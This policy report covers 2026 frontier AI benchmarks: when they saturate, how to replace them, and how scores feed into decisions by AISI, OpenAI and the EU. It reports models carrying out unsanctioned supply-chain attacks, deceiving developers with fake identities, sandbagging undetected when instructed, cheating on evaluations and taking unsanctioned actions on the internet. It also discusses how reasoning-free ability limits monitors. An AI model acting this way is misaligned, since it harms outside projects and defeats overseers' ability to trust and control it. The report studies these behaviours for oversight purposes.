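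### Other benchmarks that ran out

FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems take most mathematicians several weeks, was nearly saturated within 14 months of its launch in July 2025. The best model solved about 5% of the problems at launch, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second from the corrected set of 43. The correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, as in FrontierMath as a whole, and the early model got all of those wrong, it would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

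OpenAI reported a perfect score, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) still described the test as having 50 problems. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, because one or two remaining problems can't distinguish between future models.

METR also reached the limit of its software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A suite with few tasks longer than that can barely distinguish a model with a true time horizon of 20 hours from one with 60.

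AISI's shorter cyber tasks have the same problem. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, AISI could no longer have calculated the models' time horizons reliably.

### When to order the replacement

A commissioner can estimate how long a suite will last from the length of its longest tasks, the length the best model can manage now, and how quickly that length doubles:

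months left = doubling time × log₂(longest tasks ÷ current length)

If the longest tasks in a suite take a skilled person 16 hours, the best model can complete tasks that take that person 4 hours, and that length doubles every 4 months, the suite will be saturated after two doublings, or 8 months.

The doubling time is the weakest part of the estimate. In November 2025 AISI put it at 8 months for cyber tasks, which would have made this suite last 16 months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which reduced the suite's life to about 9 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that AISI kept raising its forecasts through 2026 and that models still progressed faster than forecast.

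The estimate of the current length can also be wrong. If a larger token budget raised it from 4 hours to 12, the suite would have less than two months left. The commissioner should therefore plan with the shortest plausible doubling time and the largest token budget it might use.

The public record contains few complete timelines for building a benchmark, but it does give the length of several stages.

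| Work | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's bounty, from launch to final deadline | 5 November 2024 to 15 March 2025 | Just over 4 months, before final acceptance |
| DSIT's corporate ranges, from closing date for bids to end of contract | 20 December 2024 to 30 April 2025 | Just over 4 months |
| European Commission's tender, from written text to start of first announced project | Before August 2025 to January 2026 | At least 5 months, before any building |
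| Zero Energy, design and construction | 2026 | 5 months |

If a tender takes 5 months, the build another 5 and acceptance 1, the replacement arrives after 11 months, which is 3 months after the suite in the example saturates. To avoid this gap, the commissioner would have to start when the best model can manage tasks of only about 2.4 hours and the suite would still seem more than hard enough.

The new suite also has to be hard enough for the models that exist when it arrives. If the trend continued, the best model would manage tasks of about 27 hours after 11 months, so a suite whose longest tasks take 32 hours would be close to saturated on delivery. A year after that, the best model would manage tasks of about 215 hours, though the trend may not last that long. At £100 an hour, the lowest rate in AISI's bounty, a single attempt by one specialist at a 215-hour task would cost £21,500.

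Arranging the contract in advance saves the most time. If the builder is already under contract, only construction and acceptance remain. Together these take six months in this example, which fits within the eight months. The Commission's three-year contracts may allow this because they include work on demand. The commissioner can also order a small batch of harder items every few months, so one wrong forecast doesn't leave it without a usable test.

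Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark while designing it. A contract could require the builder to start the next batch of tasks when the best model can complete tasks a quarter as long as the longest one in the benchmark. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the builder would have eight months before the best model could complete the longest task. Shortening the acceptance checks to save time would be a mistake, since AISI's review missed the router fault in Zero Energy.

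### What to replace it with

The right remedy depends on which use the commissioner has lost.

| Remedy | Can it rank the leaders again? | Can it show that a model is below a danger level? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder items | Yes, if they vary in difficulty | Yes, if they match the threat | Some may be impossible |
| Longer environments | Yes, especially with milestones | Yes, for long attacks | Human baselines become very expensive |
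| Active defenders | Yes | Yes, for defended networks | Results depend on the defender's skill |
| Stricter success criteria | Often | Only if the threat requires them | A model may fail the criterion and still be dangerous |
| Item generators | Only if they can raise the difficulty | Only if they can raise the difficulty | New versions of a solved task are still easy |
| Human uplift studies | Not their purpose | Yes, for help to the people tested | Slow, and participants vary |
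| Expert probing | Roughly | Only as expert judgement | Other teams can't easily repeat it |

Harder items work best when they come in several grades of difficulty. The security company Irregular sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber test into four grades. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). A commissioner with such a test would have seen large progress and could still have used the test to measure further gains.

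The grades are only a rough guide, however. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so difficulty for people may not match difficulty for models. Irregular also asks models to find previously unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. It may not know whether every such challenge has a solution, so a score of zero on the Elite grade could partly reflect impossible challenges.

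Another option is to keep the format and replace the items with recent ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test of weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but 39% on a version rebuilt from weaknesses found in the previous three months. These figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze about OpenAI's results. Contamination or harder items could explain the gap. Either way, the rebuilt test has room to measure progress again, but its difficulty could change with each new set, so a rise from 39% to 45% the next quarter might not reflect a better model.

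An item generator that only changes names, addresses and passwords protects against memorisation, but a model that knows how to carry out the attack will solve every version. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between benchmarks built from templates and other benchmarks. A generator is more useful if it can also add machines or security controls, but someone then has to check that each harder version can still be solved.

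Active defenders are probably the most important addition for AISI. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI can't tell from 12 successes out of 12 whether a competent team would have stopped the model in the first hour. Human defenders are expensive and get better with practice, whereas an AI defender is cheaper and gives repeatable tests if AISI keeps using the same version. That version will become outdated, so AISI would need to replace it from time to time and test some older attackers against both the old and new defenders.

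Making the success criteria stricter is the easiest change because the range can stay the same. Requiring five successes in a row would turn success rates of 90% and 98% into 59% and 90%. The gap looks much larger, but the same attempts provide no new information. Counting only attacks that trigger no alerts is better because it also measures the ability to avoid detection. The Last Ones imposed no penalty for triggering alerts.

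Only uplift studies can show how much a model helps people, and AISI did not measure this in Zero Energy. These studies can also reach a ceiling, if nearly everyone with AI assistance succeeds or if participants can already do the task without it. They are too slow to run on every new model, so they make more sense for the few whose benchmark scores no longer provide an upper limit. Expert probing is faster and lets experts follow up unexpected behaviour, but they may try different things with each model, so the results are a poor basis for a trend.

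### Keeping old and new scores comparable

A commissioner can connect two versions of a benchmark by keeping some items in both. AISI's full suite has grown to 96 cyber tasks, but AISI compared open and closed models on the 70-task set so that it could include older results. It also checked the comparison on the full suite with a larger token budget and found that each open model still matched the same closed ones (AISI). This is good evidence that the conclusion didn't depend on the choice of tasks.

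Suppose an old model, now withdrawn, scored 40% on the items shared by the old and new suites. A new model scores 70% on those items and 50% on the whole new suite. The new model's odds of success on the shared items are 3.5 times the old model's (2.33 ÷ 0.67). If the same ratio holds on the whole new suite, where the new model's odds are 1, the old model's odds would be 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29, which is equivalent to a score of about 22%.

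This shortcut assumes that the items within each set are about equally hard. Item response theory can produce the same kind of estimate when they aren't. In both cases, the shared items need to include some that the old model failed and some that it passed, and they need to stay secret. If the new model had memorised them, its advantage would look too large, and the commissioner would underestimate how well the old model would have done on the new suite.

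If the versions have no items in common, the commissioner can run the same models on both. Open-weight models are convenient for this because no developer can change or withdraw them once the tester has a copy. But the models must partly succeed on both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on The Last Ones and failed Zero Energy completely, which shows that Zero Energy is harder but not by how much. An intermediate range, or recorded milestones within Zero Energy, would have linked the two much better.

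The commissioner should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round of models, before the old one is completely saturated. Pooling scores from several benchmarks also helps a series continue when one benchmark is lost, but a model tested on only one of them is harder to compare with the rest. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider uncertainty interval because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

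### When to retire and publish it

Evaluators can stop using a benchmark for some models before others. AISI should no longer rely on The Last Ones range to set an upper limit on what the leading closed models can do. It could keep using the range for open-weight models for perhaps another half-year, since AISI found that these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. After that, it could still use the range to check quickly that a new test set-up works.

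Publishing a retired benchmark lets outsiders check old results and tune their own tools without using up secret items. But publication can't be undone, so the commissioner should first make sure that no current decision depends on the benchmark and that the builder's contract permits publication. The commissioner should also remove any items that the replacement benchmark still uses, or keep the whole retired benchmark private if too little would remain.

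How much of a retired benchmark is safe to publish depends more on its content than on its age. A set of ordinary programming tasks can usually be published in full. A question about making a dangerous pathogen can remain hazardous long after every leading model answers it correctly, so the commissioner should publish only the design, the scores and harmless examples. A cyber range falls between these cases. Its machines may contain only well-known weaknesses, but the complete range would give people a ready-made environment for training attacking agents. AISI could let approved researchers use the range under supervision and publish only the list of steps and redacted transcripts.

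## Using results in decisions about frontier models

A commissioner can retire a benchmark at any time, but people who work for developers, regulators, purchasing departments or ministers usually decide what to do about the scores, and they are rarely required to do anything.

| Decision | Who decides | What the law or agreement requires | Is a score binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and safeguards after voluntary testing | The developer | The access that the developer agreed to give | No |
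| EU enforcement | The European Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | Developers must give access and carry out requested measures | No, but it can help justify a request backed by fines |
| Public procurement | The department buying the system | A choice based on published criteria | Only if the department made it a criterion |
| Advice to ministers and the public | Officials advise and ministers decide | Nothing specific to benchmarks | No |

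In Britain, AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration, so it has no power to delay a release. A score can still affect decisions made under the developer's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at each. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. An outside result could change the level they assign or their view of the safeguards.

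Benchmark scores could have more effect if governments used them to decide which models to buy. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a British department has to judge bids against criteria it has published, so it could reject any model that fails a stated test of safeguards. The test would need to suit the model's intended use. A high score on a cyber range makes a model more useful to a security team but is no reason to buy it as a chatbot for benefit claimants. A rejected bidder would probably also demand to see the test items, which is a problem if they are meant to be kept secret. No government seems to have announced a purchase that depended on a commissioned benchmark.

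### How the EU can act on a result

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A benchmark could contribute to a fine through four steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
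3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

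For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. But the Act sets no pass mark, and a high score is not an offence. A developer whose model scores 95% on a cyberattack benchmark may have complied fully if it assessed the risk and put adequate safeguards in place. The score matters mainly in the third step, as evidence for the Commission's concern. The score can also lead to a legal duty without a fine, because the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in talks binding.

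The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so the Commission needs results that can withstand a challenge. The Code of Practice is a useful guide to what that requires, although its standards apply to developers' own evaluations of systemic risk. For internal validity, developers need enough items and runs, protection against contamination, and a close reading of transcripts. For external validity, they have to document how the test environment differs from real use. They can support reproducibility through peer review or by having an independent party repeat the evaluation.

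That last standard is the hardest to meet when the benchmark is secret. The Commission could have a second contractor repeat the test confidentially, ideally before it requests any measure, because a failed repetition would be much more embarrassing in court.

The Commission also has to consider who does the testing, because experts appointed under Article 92 must be independent of AI providers. SecureBio, a member of the consortium that builds the Commission's biological tests, also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before release, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards. That doesn't make SecureBio's work biased, but someone would probably question its independence if the Commission appointed it to evaluate an OpenAI model. The AI Office could avoid the problem by running SecureBio's test items itself.

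By early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine or requested any measure based on a benchmark. This is unsurprising, since it had held its powers for only four months and its contractors had started work only that year.

### Advice after the Zero Energy result

Britain has come closest to official action on the results of a commissioned test. Help Net Security reported that SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models solved. When AISI announced the result on 1 December, the NCSC published advice alongside it.

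Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they can't maintain them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Engadget reported that the NCSC also advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

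Haigh wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and the range had no cloud services. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

He also acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The result changed only how urgently the NCSC gave it. That is a reasonable use of an imperfect test, because organisations would benefit from following the advice even if AISI had overestimated the models.

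The effect on ministers is harder to trace. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the Prime Minister had received the findings before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The findings may have influenced him, but so may the cyberattack that disabled many of the country's online benefit services the week before.

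AISI does not normally tell ministers what to do with its results. When it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the government said the report was meant to inform decision makers, not to recommend policy (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). This separation protects AISI from the suspicion that it adjusts scores to suit a policy, but it leaves other officials, who may know much less about the test, to work out what the scores imply.

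### GPT-6 Astra from test to release

AISI's pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra shows how much an outsider can learn about a developer's decision. AISI designed the main test itself rather than commissioning it, after models had attacked real open-source software projects. But a commissioned test would also depend on the developer to act on its results.

AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI wanted to know whether the model would leave its assigned target and carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in an outside software project that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so the model could not reach any real system. AISI had the filters against cyber misuse switched off.

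According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried the attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for the behaviour, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. After AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The gap between 12% and 29.2% is too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the 12% is only about 3 points. AISI may have used another version of the model, changed the scenarios or counted attacks differently, but it is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened.

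The headline's "despite being told not to" fits the second set of instructions, under which complete attacks were rare. The 29.2% seems to come from the less explicit instructions. The difference matters for decisions because clearer instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would still expect about 40 attacks, or about 10 to 140 given the uncertainty.

The result also depends on whether Astra believed its actions were real. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nobody could be harmed, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on live systems. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI was running further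 experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff and used another model to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. That model flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than its predecessor.

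Both results can be correct, because most coding tasks don't combine a nearly impossible challenge with an internet connection that seems to have been left open by mistake. Instead of averaging the two results, a company that wants a coding assistant should give more weight to OpenAI's test, and one that plans to run cyber agents should give more to AISI's.

### What OpenAI did with the outside results

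OpenAI published AISI's findings, including the unfavourable ones, on 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra. It also introduced monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI attributed the design to its experience of running Astra internally, although the monitoring would also be a sensible response to AISI's test. OpenAI does not seem to have named any safeguard that it added because of AISI's result.

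Another AISI test is more closely connected to OpenAI's stated reasoning. AISI measured how long a person would take to solve mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for monitoring, because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI cited the finding alongside a similar one of its own and said it had no current plans to offer Astra in a mode without reasoning, but it did not claim that AISI had changed those plans.

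AISI also found a fault that OpenAI could fix directly. Outside testers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of these summaries were missing. AISI had intended to use the summaries to monitor its own cyber tests.

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on an internal Safeguards Report, of which it published only a summary. It withheld some details because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep details of the safeguards secret, but not to conceal how it made the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI's results arrived before OpenAI's leaders had decided, whether AISI gave private advice, or what result would have delayed the release. A developer could safely answer most of these questions by publishing a dated list of outside findings, with its response to each or its reason for not acting.

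### How a score becomes a threshold decision

A score leads to a decision only if someone has decided what level would be worrying. OpenAI, for example, defines a High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It uses biology tests, including one with virology questions from SecureBio, to help judge whether a model has reached that level.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
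|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score that would put someone in the top fifth of experts. The tacit knowledge threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treated it as High.

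The result on the tacit knowledge test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The scores are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra is well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, but above it if they count as right or are left out, which gives 38 of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's cautious choice makes sense for measuring capability, because someone who gets past the refusals may get the answers.

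Comparing a model with the best experts may still be too demanding for a threshold about novices. A novice could get a lot of help from a model that is only as good as an average virologist, and the 36 virologists who took SecureBio's test averaged 22.1%. Comparing models with that average instead would not have changed the decision about Astra, but it could change the decision about a weaker model.

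### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

A tester may need only one genuine success to show that a model has a capability. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra succeeded at both without expert guidance, which contributed to OpenAI's judgement that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. That limits what we can conclude about other targets, but it doesn't invalidate the successes OpenAI observed.

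Success on a benchmark is useful for these decisions only if it is genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI suspected contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the version rebuilt from recent weaknesses (OpenAI).

A low score can support a claim that a model lacks a capability only under three conditions:

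- **Elicitation.** Testers gave the model suitable tools, enough tokens and a fair chance to answer. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that it does so unprompted, but it makes a low score harder to trust.
- **Coverage.** The items include the routes a real attacker might take. AISI acknowledged that its alignment tests covered only a small range of undesired behaviours, so a clean result would not have shown that Astra was generally safe.
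- **Difficulty.** The test is no harder than the threat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet it did very well on The Last Ones, a weaker network. Its failure says little about the danger to a small company with poor defences.

The test also has to be large enough. If a model scores 45% on a 100-item benchmark with a threshold of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's true rate could be above the threshold. A government that wants to be fairly sure the model is below 50% should require a score of 40% or less. This margin allows for chance but not for the possibility that poor elicitation lowered the score.

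### The cost of false alarms and misses

Even a very good test will produce some false alarms, where a government acts against a harmless model, and some misses, where it fails to act against a dangerous one. Lowering the threshold for acting reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a government tests 100 models, of which 20 could carry out the attack it fears. The numbers in this table are invented, and the harm from one false alarm is set at 1.

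| Act if the score is at least | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 1 | 25 | 27 | **34** |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 12 | **20** | 48 |
| 70% | 1 | 9 | **10** | 28 | 91 |

The best threshold is 70% if the two mistakes are equally costly, 50% if a miss is three times as bad, and 30% if it is ten times as bad. More generally, if *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the government should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than:

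*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as acting against a safe one, a decision-maker should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 9%, even if the model is probably safe.

The consequences depend on the action as well as the danger. Another week of tests is a fairly small burden on a developer, so a weak warning can justify it. Withdrawing a model from the European market could disrupt thousands of businesses, so the Commission would need much stronger evidence. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds on the same benchmark. In the example, a score of 30% could trigger expert probing, 50% extra safeguards, and 70% a restriction on access. Nine dangerous models would score too low to be restricted, but experts would still probe eight of them.

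A developer has an incentive to set the threshold too high, because it suffers most of the harm from a false alarm while the public suffers much of the harm from a miss. A safety institute may have the opposite incentive, because people will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delayed product. Elected ministers or a regulator should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake, and the testers should estimate how often each would occur.

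They should also decide before they see the results. OpenAI had started to replace its tests for the Critical level in biology before it began testing Astra, so it is less likely to have chosen the new ones to suit the model. It based the new thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but it called them preliminary and said that several were difficult to set. Astra fell below all four thresholds, and nobody yet knows whether a model just above them would be much more dangerous than one just below.

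### Objections to relying on these tests

A common complaint is that testers get too little time. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning in bulk on only two of those days. It found little misbehaviour, but warned that this was not substantial evidence either way because the testing period was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested. AISI ran out of time for its agentic tests of how easily people can monitor Astra. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations.

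Running many copies at once helps, but it doesn't give the tester time to find a fault, fix it and start again. A typical successful run by Astra on Zero Energy took almost two days, so a tester with three days could not repeat it after finding a broken server.

Developers can reply that testing continues after release, which is a fair answer for hosted models. AISI published its fuller account of Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after the launch, and OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts at any time. Open-weight models need the longest testing before release because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

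Relying on developers' consent is a more serious problem in Britain and the United States than in the EU. AISI needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model, switch off its filters and read its reasoning. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to the older model's reasoning. A developer that disliked a report could offer less help next time. AISI published the Astra findings, which suggests that this risk has not silenced it, but outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish.

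Article 92 lets the Commission require access when a developer refuses it, but the resulting tests may not be as good as those done with voluntary access. A developer that gives access only because the law requires it has little reason to explain which tools and prompts bring out the model's best performance.

AISI should not publish instructions for a convincing supply-chain attack, but it could publish the number of runs, the model version and the rule for counting an attack without helping attackers. Publishing these details next to both figures would probably have explained the difference between 12% and 29.2%.

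The last complaint is that people use benchmarks for purposes they were not built for. For example, a commentator cited the American lead over Chinese models to support export controls, but CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not test that policy. Testers can't prevent this, but they can add a sentence next to every headline score to explain what the score doesn't show. Haigh did this well for Zero Energy. Officials who brief ministers should copy that sentence into the briefing instead of leaving it in a technical report.

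### The outside review of AISI

After agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, AISI commissioned METR to review how it assesses the risks of its work. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked an outside project. The update and study are useful, but an organisation investigating itself may not question the assumptions that led to the mistake.

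METR builds and runs similar tests, so it knows the subject very well, and few other organisations could do the work. But it is less detached than an auditor from another field would be. Its staff have co-written research with AISI staff, and it uses the Inspect Evals collection that AISI helps to fund. This probably matters little for finding technical faults, but it matters more if the review has to judge whether AISI should have run the test at all.

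METR does not seem to have published its conclusions yet. A favourable review would strengthen the case that AISI can run dangerous tests safely, but it would not show that AISI's scores are accurate or its thresholds sensible. To check the scores, AISI could give an independent reviewer the logs behind one influential result, such as the 29.2%, and ask them to recount it. The reviewer could publish the total and any disagreements without releasing the attacks.
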